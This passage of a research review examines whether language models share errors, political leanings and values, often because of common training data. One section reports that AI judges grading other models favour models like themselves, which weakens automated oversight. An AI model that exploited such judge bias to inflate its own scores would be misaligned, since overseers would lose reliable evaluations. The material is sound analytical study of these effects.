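Kim and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement if the others stay the same.

| Characteristic of the pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (different companies, average accuracy) | 0.602 | 0.398 |
| Same company | +0.022 | +0.066 |
| Same base architecture | no data | +0.076 |
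| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.055 | +0.014 |
| The other more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.054 | +0.013 |
| Extra effect if both are more accurate | +0.026 | +0.023 |

The predicted agreement between two HELM models from different companies is about 0.74 (0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026) if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 0.52 if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Accuracy therefore predicts shared mistakes on HELM much better than a shared developer does. Company and architecture matter more on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where models of similar size also agreed more.

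The regression did not include training data as a variable, which would have been difficult because few developers publish their corpora. The variables for company and architecture may still reflect some of its influence. A company can reuse a corpus from one model to the next. Many entries on Hugging Face's leaderboard are adaptations of another developer's base model, so two entries with the same architecture may also share the same pretraining. The regression can't separate the effect of shared training data from the effects of a shared company or architecture.

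It also leaves much of the variation unexplained, about 39% on HELM and 66% on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Shared corpora could explain part of that, and so could shared post-training data. The reported margins of error are probably too small as well, because each Hugging Face model appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Kim and colleagues say their work partly tests the component-sharing hypothesis of Bommasani and colleagues, but it leaves out pretraining data, the component that matters most for the question here.

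### Similarity and AI judges

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is. Suppose that two models give probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o) to each option *o* of a question. If each model picked an option at random according to its own probabilities, the chance of their picking the same one would be

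c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o).

Write a₁ and a₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the right option, and n for the number of options. Goel and colleagues assume that independent models would agree at the rate

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) · average of 1/(n − 1).

The first term covers agreement on right answers, and the rest covers accidental agreement on wrong ones. Their measure, called CAPA, is the observed excess as a share of the largest possible excess:

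CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means that the models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means that they agree less. Comparing probabilities instead of top answers avoids some misleading results. For example, if one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are nearly identical.

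By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues were mainly interested in how this affects AI judges, models that grade other models' work. They had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves. Even after adjustment for the models' true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% against 41%.

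Shared mistakes can cause this without any favoritism. Kim and colleagues studied the simple case in which the judge marks an answer as right if it matches the judge's own. The error in the resulting score is then

P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

Suppose a judge grades answers against its own and is right on 80% of questions. A model is right on 60%, including 5% that the judge gets wrong, so both are wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the model gains 9 points for shared mistakes and loses 5 for correct answers that the judge rejects, so it scores 64% instead of 60%. If they chose the same wrong answer only a third of the time, the gains and losses would cancel. In the leaderboard data, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

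Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs, the stronger model gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike.

### What independent models would do

All these results compare the models' agreement with a null model, the agreement we would expect if the models were independent. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the conclusion can depend on the choice of null model. Their criticism carries some weight because Garg also co-wrote the leaderboard study.

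The problem is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of easy and hard yes-or-no questions, and that each of two models gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. The models are independent, so on any given question, one model's success tells us nothing about the other's. Each is right 70% of the time overall. A null model based on accuracy alone predicts that they will agree on

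0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the questions. On the easy questions, however, they agree 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, and on the hard ones 0.25 + 0.25 = 50%. The average is 66%.

The extra eight points come entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions. In general, the gap is twice the covariance between the two models' chances of success, so it grows if the same questions are hard for both. CAPA for this pair, calculated from their answers, would be (0.66 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.19, although it is supposed to be 0 for independent models.

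Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only wrong answers, but they assume that all wrong options are equally attractive. They acknowledge that some may be closer to the truth than others. If 60% of wrong answers went to one tempting option and 20% to each of the other two, independent models would agree 44% of the time when both were wrong. If the tempting option attracted 75% of the wrong answers, they would agree 59% of the time, about as often as the HELM models did.

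To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly success depends on ability, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers treated each option as a separate item, so the method could also learn that a particular wrong option was popular. They fitted it to slightly different sets of models from the same two leaderboards and checked how far the remaining errors, the ones that it failed to predict, still correlated between models.

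Most of the excess agreement disappeared. Some pairs went from a strong positive correlation to a slightly negative one. When Jo and colleagues kept ability but left out difficulty, the correlations were as high as in the earlier studies, so the drop came from including difficulty.

This doesn't settle the matter, because a null model can be too flexible. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however similar the models, some sufficiently flexible null model treats the models' answers as independent. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement they won't count as evidence of similarity.

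A question's difficulty may itself partly reflect shared training data. A wrong option can be tempting because anyone who half-remembered the subject would choose it, or because thousands of web pages repeat the same misconception. Item response theory treats both as properties of the question. If a shared corpus made a question hard for every model, the method would remove the kind of agreement that a common canon is expected to produce.

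### Why similar models can look independent

Jo and colleagues' other main finding is that likeness is hardest to detect where all the models are alike. Suppose every model in a study learned from web pages that name Sydney as the capital of Australia. They would all get the capital wrong, and a researcher who saw only their answers would conclude that the question is very hard. Adding models that learned from atlases would show that the question is easy and that the original models share an error.

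The same thing happened with real data. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the excess correlations were little more than noise. As they added models from other companies, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared, although those models' answers had not changed.

The researchers repeated the test with 57 simple models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should have much in common. The forests seemed independent when the researchers analyzed them without other kinds of models. Their similarity appeared once the researchers added logistic regressions, neural networks and 25 artificial models that answered at random except that a fixed share of their answers were correct.

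The HELM data therefore can't distinguish between two explanations. The models may make the same mistakes only because some questions are hard, or they may be so similar that the test can't detect their similarity. Hugging Face's leaderboard is more informative because it has a wider range of contributors. The models there formed two clusters that seemed to follow developer and model family. The clusters didn't match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share more errors than question difficulty explains.

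The influence of Common Crawl is especially hard to detect because nearly all the available models learned from it, leaving few to compare them with. Models trained on Common Pile or Common Corpus would make a useful comparison group, even if they were too weak to work well as assistants.

### Forecasts

Forecasts test whether models also share errors of judgment, unlike exam questions, which have fixed answers that many web pages state. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced, to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so a forecast of 0.7 for something that didn't happen has an error of +0.7.

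The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

Some of the questions dated from as early as 2019, so the models may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%, which flagged 27.1% of the questions. Excluding the flagged questions raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. Leaked answers therefore don't seem to explain the result, though the rule misses questions whose answers only one or two of the models had learned, and removes some that were just easy.

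A more serious problem, which also affects Fukui's study of scripts, is that subtracting the same numbers (here the outcomes) from two series makes them correlate. Suppose two forecasters each give heads a probability of 50% on every toss of a fair coin. Both have an error of −0.5 on every head and +0.5 on every tail, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither forecaster has done anything wrong.

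If two sets of forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, the correlation between their errors is V / (V + v), where V is the variance of the outcomes and v is the variance of each set of forecasts. If 40% of events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.28, the correlation is about 0.75. Spiro's models had some skill, so this is not the right baseline for them, but a correlation of 0.77 is clearly less remarkable than it sounds.

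Spiro compares this correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but takes those figures from earlier research. Calculating the correlation between individual Metaculus users on the same questions would be a much better test. However, chance can't explain all of the models' error. Metaculus's combined human forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. Much of the models' error was therefore avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news.

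Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the human forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than expected if people were just moving toward the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

Before ChatGPT's release, people's average errors across five subject areas already correlated with the models' at 0.87. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training text. That may be right, but a correlation based on five data points is very weak evidence for it.

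### Open-ended answers

Most requests to assistants have no single right answer, so similar answers to them are not errors in the usual sense, but they can still limit what people read and think of. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to over 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and presented detailed results for 25. They compared answers by using software to turn each text into a long list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity of the lists, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning.

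The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 0.81, and Mansour and Heckel's classifier also struggled to tell their answers apart. Both models described an iPhone case with phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Answers from a single model were even more repetitive, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

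In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time. They saw two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises much the same objection as Jo and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues compared their results only with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, whoever writes them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* does acknowledge that this figure only illustrates the scale.

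Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Using the original study's data, they found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so the lowest averages were about the same as the similarity between answers with different ideas.

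In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests of repetition within a model, 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. Among pairs with different ideas, the share was 20% when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 32% when a clustering program did. The repetition is therefore real, but considerably smaller than it appeared in the original comparison.

Another of the original statistics is hard to interpret. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and found that they came from about eight models. Completely distinct models would give 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the figure would be about 22 if the answers contained no trace of which model wrote them. Eight is closer to the figure for distinct models than to the figure for indistinguishable ones, and nobody knows what 25 human writers would score.

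Schaeffer and colleagues found that the metaphors were even more concentrated than "two groups" implies. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers from their own set of 15 newer models and in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the latter. The remaining answers used many different comparisons, each of them rare. When the researchers asked for unexpected imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The models can evidently produce other ideas but seldom do so unless asked.

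Whether 80% or 90% is too much depends on what people would write. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that often uses it may be accurately reproducing human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers online from what were meant to be human participants, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which both people and models did creative tasks, and the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. This is better evidence of excessive similarity than a high cosine value alone.

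Neither side has identified the cause. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, post-training, memorization and contamination with other models' text as possible causes, and leave the question to future research.

### What shared mistakes cost

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, two firms that share an accurate algorithm can hire worse people than if each had used its own evaluators. In a small example, three people apply to two firms, which hire one each, in random order. One applicant is outstanding and the other two are of no use to either firm. Each firm's own evaluator identifies the outstanding applicant half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. The algorithm identifies her 70% of the time and otherwise ranks at random, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

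| | Chance that firm A hires her | Chance that firm B hires her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 46% | 46% | 92% |
| Only firm A uses the algorithm | 54% | 41% | 95% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

Firm A does better with the algorithm whether firm B uses it (45% against 41%) or not (54% against 46%). The same is true for firm B, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than when they started, at 45% instead of 46%. If the shared ranking puts the outstanding applicant last, neither firm hires her, whereas separate rankings would give her another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

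The loss in this example is small and depends on the algorithm's accuracy. If the algorithm recognized her less than 60% of the time, a firm whose rival used it would prefer its own evaluator. If it recognized her more than 75% of the time, sharing it would be better than using two evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a harmful range exists, but not that real algorithms fall within it. The best result comes when only one firm uses the algorithm, which suggests that an independent second opinion can be valuable even if less accurate.

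Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, reply that applicants can gain from monoculture. If all firms use the same ranking, an applicant who is good enough for one is good enough for all, and can choose the firm she likes best. If firms rank independently, she may get only one offer, from a firm near the bottom of her list. In the paper's model, every applicant who finds a job under monoculture gets her first choice, but some applicants become less likely to find any job. The paper's measure of applicants' welfare is based on where people find jobs, so it doesn't capture the harm to someone whom every firm rejects.

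Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by having 20 language models rate 60 real résumés for 30 real jobs. They first assumed that each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Not all of the 20% is due to shared mistakes, because a bad résumé should be rejected everywhere.

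The researchers then simulated a market in which each firm hires one person. As Peng and Garg predicted, the applicants who found jobs got better matches when all firms used the same language model. Applying to more firms also helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job in that market, but multiplied it by about seven when firms chose at random.

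Among the markets with language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection. The latest models' greater accuracy apparently outweighed the loss of diversity. The researchers judged good hires by their own subjective ratings of some of the résumés, so this result is suggestive at best.

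Other researchers doubt that sharing has to be harmful. In simulations of both hiring models, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives every firm the average of the estimates the firms would otherwise have made independently. This average can be at least as accurate as the separate estimates, because their independent errors partly cancel. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly if firms respond strategically to the shared ranking instead of following it. For instance, a firm that expects its rivals to pursue the same top candidates might make an offer to someone ranked lower.

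Averaging does little for errors that come from gaps in shared data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study what happens when several classifiers learn from one dataset. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a group makes up one in a thousand people, a random sample of a thousand has about a 37% chance of including none of its members. If five firms train their classifiers on the same sample, that is also the chance that all five classifiers lack data on the group, and they may all reject its qualified members. If each firm has its own sample, the chance that all five lack this data falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues show that training several classifiers on the same data with different random choices can reduce errors that depend on those choices,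 but reducing errors due to missing data generally requires more data.

Web corpora are so large that a group is unlikely to be missing by chance. Filters are a more likely cause, and they remove the same kinds of pages however large the crawl is. A developer who downloaded ten times as many pages and applied C4's blocklist would still lose most pages that discuss sex education.

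## Whether models share political and moral stances

Filters that remove the same kinds of pages from every corpus could also tilt the opinions in the remaining text. Political questions have no answer key, so researchers can't look for shared errors as they do with exam questions. Ceron and colleagues instead measured the stances in several training corpora, asked models trained on those corpora about the same policies, and checked whether the models' stances matched those in their training data. They define a stance as consistent support for or opposition to a policy, whether or not anyone would call it a bias.

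### Political documents in the corpora

The researchers drew 500,000 documents at random from Dolma 3, and 200,000 each from RefinedWeb, The Pile and Dolmino 3 (the midtraining data for Olmo 3). They left out code, mathematics and documents that weren't in English. They also examined the data from two steps of Olmo 3's post-training.

Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan wording (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions a document takes, and what it leaves out. If one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left- or right-leaning, the final label was the left or right one. If one chose left and the other right, the final label was Gemma's.

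| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction data | Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Preference tuning of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

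Most documents in every dataset are neutral, usually because they have nothing to do with politics. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining and midtraining data. Both groups cover the federal government, the climate and China. Minority rights and affordable housing are more typical of the left-leaning documents, while taxation, Christianity and gun laws are more typical of the right-leaning ones.

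The labels contain many errors. On 2,923 American news articles that human annotators had rated, the two models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. There are also so many neutral documents that if the models mislabeled just one in a hundred as political, these errors would make up about a fifth of the RefinedWeb documents labeled political. The labels were more accurate on web documents from Dolma, but that test included no neutral documents.

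The ratio also depends on what counts as the political center. The prompt defines left and right by the views of Democrats and Republicans, so a page in favor of public health insurance could count as left-leaning even if a European conservative wrote it.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets and classified each outlet by the slant human annotators had found in its articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of these documents in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the corpora seem to reproduce an imbalance among popular news sites and add little to it.

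### The models' answers

The researchers questioned the models with 239 statements from voting advice applications, which help people in seven European countries compare their views with those of political parties. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Each statement had six versions, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, and the researchers combined each version with 12 different instructions. They asked for 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement.

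Write r for a model's average response to a statement, from −1 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees). Let a be 1 if agreeing means supporting the policy, and −1 if it means opposing it. The model's stance on a policy is then

average of a · r over the statements about that policy.

For the corpora, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. If s documents support a policy and o oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

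(s − o) / (s + o).

In The Pile, 1,061 sampled documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a stance of 748/1,374, or 0.54. The same calculation gives these scores for all eight policies:

| Policy | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| More social welfare | 0.37 | 0.36 |
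| Open foreign policy | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | −0.47 | −0.41 |

The correlation between these two columns is 0.997, and the average across all pairs of the four corpora is 0.96. The corpora lean the same way on every policy, but not always equally strongly. For example, The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 on foreign policy and free markets.

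The models' political stances mostly matched those in the corpora, favoring welfare, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposing free-market policies. Pythia was the main exception, with a slight leaning toward restricting migration and no clear stance on foreign policy or budgets.

Ceron and colleagues then correlated each model's eight stances with those of its training data. The average correlation across seven pairs of model and dataset was 0.88. Five of the pairs involve versions of Olmo 3, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb correlated at 0.88, with a wide confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia and The Pile correlated at 0.66, which is not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the many invalid answers from Pythia, which is a base model.

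### What the match between data and models means

A shared left-wing lean could produce a correlation as high as 0.88 even if no model had learned how strongly its corpus supports each policy. Four of the eight policies are left-wing and four are right-wing, so any left-leaning model or corpus will tend to have four positive scores and four negative ones. A model that scored 0.3 on every left-wing policy and −0.3 on every right-wing one would have stances that correlate at 0.90 with The Pile's and 0.91 with RefinedWeb's, although its lean would be equally strong on, say, the environment and foreign policy.

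The result for models is therefore good evidence that they lean the same way as their data, but weak evidence that they match it on individual policies. The corpora match each other more closely than the models match their data. Making a positive score mean "left" for all eight policies removes the pattern of alternating signs, but The Pile and RefinedWeb still correlate at 0.98.

The three models in the study have no major web corpus in common, yet the corpora and most of the models leaned the same way. Models can therefore share a political lean without sharing a dataset. A developer who replaced one of these corpora with another would probably get a model with much the same politics.

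The corpora still aren't independent, since RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 both come from Common Crawl. The Pile is the better comparison because most of its text comes from elsewhere, and it has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four. But the model trained on it, Pythia, has the least clear stances, so the evidence from models comes mainly from Olmo 3 and Falcon 2. Even in The Pile, most political documents may come from web pages, as biomedical papers and code are seldom political.

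The study covers only English, so it can't show whether corpora in other languages lean the same way. It also relies on language models to judge political text, and these may be politically biased themselves. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an experiment in which people had judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral. Naming the party behind a statement changed the language models' judgments even for center-left and center-right parties, whereas people were biased only about extreme ones. Party names on web pages could bias Ceron and colleagues' classifiers in the same way. Their human annotators also disagreed fairly often, most of all about budget cuts.

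Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that correlation doesn't establish cause. Changing the data might not change the model's stances by a corresponding amount, and they didn't test this.

### More skew in the instruction data

The instruction data for Olmo 3 has a smaller share of political documents than any of the pretraining corpora, but its left-leaning documents outnumber its right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1. Stances are also significantly stronger in the instruction data than in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and in the preference data on three.

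Some of this skew may come from examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Keywords for common topics in the political part of the post-training data include "stereotypes", "harmful", "inclusive" and "respect". A reply that declines to write a joke about an ethnic group could easily count as left-leaning under the prompt, even if the developer only meant to prevent insults. The model might still learn a more general political lesson from thousands of such replies.

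Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining already establishes the match between data and model, since the correlation rises only from 0.91 for the base model to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. However, a correlation stays the same if all of a model's stances double in strength, so it can show that fine-tuning kept the same pattern of opinions but not how much more firmly the model expresses them. The base model does lean in the same direction as the finished assistant, so instruction data can't be the only source of the lean.

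### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 United States Supreme Court cases, which give its correlations a firmer basis than eight broad policies would. The cases come from a survey in which at least 1,500 Americans per case said whether they agreed with the court. In one case, the court ruled that states couldn't ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 77% of Republicans but 29% of Democrats agreed.

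The researchers asked eight models about each case 30 times. They also searched five corpora for documents with keywords from each case and had Llama 3 rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. For a case about lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma. On a sample of 80 documents, Llama's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a human's.

The answers of two OLMo versions, both trained on Dolma, correlated with the stances in that corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. At 0.63, the corpus accounts for about 40% of the variation in a model's answers. Most models did not correlate significantly with public opinion, and both OLMo versions were significantly closer to Dolma than to any human group. The larger Llama 3 model correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference too small to be reliable.

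A correlation with a corpus doesn't show that a model learned from it. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data are secret. Xu and colleagues suggest that these corpora have similar leanings, which fits Ceron and colleagues' later finding of a 0.96 correlation between corpora. If so, a model could correlate with any of them just because that corpus resembles the data the model learned from.

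The two exceptions were T0 and BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose training data may not closely resemble English corpora. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers and their post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found very high correlations. The results may differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Instruction data probably contain little about particular court cases, but even a few thousand polite refusals can have a general political leaning.

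### Moral distinctions in base models

A model's moral judgments also depend on whether it can tell different moral concerns apart. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five moral concerns inside seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and inside their post-trained versions. The five concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

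As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers gave each model about 200 short scenarios for every concern, such as acts of cruelty for care. For each layer they computed

v = (average h for care scenarios) − (average h for other scenarios),

which points from other scenarios toward those about care. They then fed in Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern and measured how far the model's representation of each post lay in the direction of v. If the base model distinguishes care from other matters, posts about care should score higher.

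The scores separated relevant posts from the comparison group for all five concerns in all seven base models, though sometimes only slightly. In the weakest cases, the score ranked a relevant post above a comparison post a little more than 55% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the best separation for each case, which makes the results look somewhat stronger. But the distinctions evidently affect what models write. When the researchers added a multiple of v to a model's internal representation, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to that multiple in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

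Post-training sharpened the moral distinction for care in the smaller Llama model and the one for sanctity in Mistral's model, but weakened all five distinctions in the smallest Qwen model. So the base models share a set of moral distinctions, which developers then seem to change in different ways.

A model can represent a moral concern without endorsing it. It has to distinguish betrayal from cruelty to predict the next sentence of a novel, regardless of which it would condemn as an assistant. Yu and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with models that share moral concepts but prioritize different ones.

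In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Models often judged the same dilemma differently in different languages. The researchers found that the explanations of the best-performing model, Qwen 3.5, used mostly utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, in every language except Hindi.

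Farid and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for phrases matching its answers, to see whether its moral reasoning in different languages came from the same texts. DCLM supplied over 90% of the matching documents for English answers but 18% for Russian ones. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can develop from different training texts.

That would support the idea that models can agree without a common corpus, but the evidence is indirect. The analysis of reasoning was done on Qwen and the search on OLMo 2. Only about 3% of the words in OLMo 2's English answers matched the training data exactly, and exact matches can identify copied phrases but not the pages from which the model learned to reason.

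### Variety among people and among models

Models that agree with each other might only reflect a consensus among people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chosen to be representative of their countries. The study accompanies Community Alignment, a large public dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers.

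Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday requests for things like travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four answers. One was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3, and the researchers selected the other three to express opposite values and a balance between them. Most of the choices were between secular and traditional values, or between self-expression and survival (roughly, personal freedom against economic and physical security). An answer scored 1 if it was secular or favored self-expression, 0 if it expressed the opposite value, and 0.5 if it was balanced.

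In every country, people's average scores were widely scattered around the balanced point. The researchers then had 21 models write their own answers to the same requests, and GPT-4o scored the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of the people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in variety because it measured people less precisely. If the two scales had equal numbers of requests, each person's score on a scale depended on about seven choices, while each model's depended on 21 answers. People who chose at random among the three selected answers would have scores with a standard deviation of 0.15. People also picked from a set designed to contain opposing values, while models could answer freely. Neither problem explains why the models' average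 is so far from the people's, since chance would scatter scores in both directions.

The models had learned to express a much wider range of values than their usual answers showed. When they gave four separate answers to the same request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one favored survival 30% of the time. When the researchers asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

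The lean was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. If post-training had given each model one fixed set of values, we would expect more similar results across languages. Differences in the texts available in each language could explain the variation, but so could weaker post-training in languages other than English.

### When a shared stance comes from the questionnaire

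Several recent surveys of models' values also found strong agreement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with people on ten basic values and found the models grouped tightly at the edge of the human range, with smaller open models more scattered. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models chose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas, and the resulting value profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. Each profile averages a model's choices, so models could disagree on many dilemmas and still have nearly identical profiles.

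Models can also agree on a questionnaire because they share answering habits. Suppose ten models have no view on a new tax, but all tend to pick the first option. They will appear to support the tax if "agree" is listed first and to oppose it if "disagree" is listed first. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that a real stance should stay the same when the options are reordered or the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

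The order of the answer options can affect a model's measured stance. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of opinions, where reversing the options usually reversed the measured effect of the mixture. Other instruction-tuned models in the study were also sensitive to the order. Researchers can limit this problem by asking each question with the options in both orders, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does.

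How similar models' answers look also depends on how the answers are collected. If each of ten models gives "agree" a probability of 51%, and the researcher records only the most likely answer, all ten will answer "agree" every time. With repeated random sampling, the same models would look almost evenly divided. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that this choice significantly affected how closely models resembled people on the World Values Survey, as did letting a model reason before it answered. He recommends dozens of samples per question. He also warns that a model can match people's average answers without matching how their answers to different questions are related, such as a tendency for people with one opinion to hold another.

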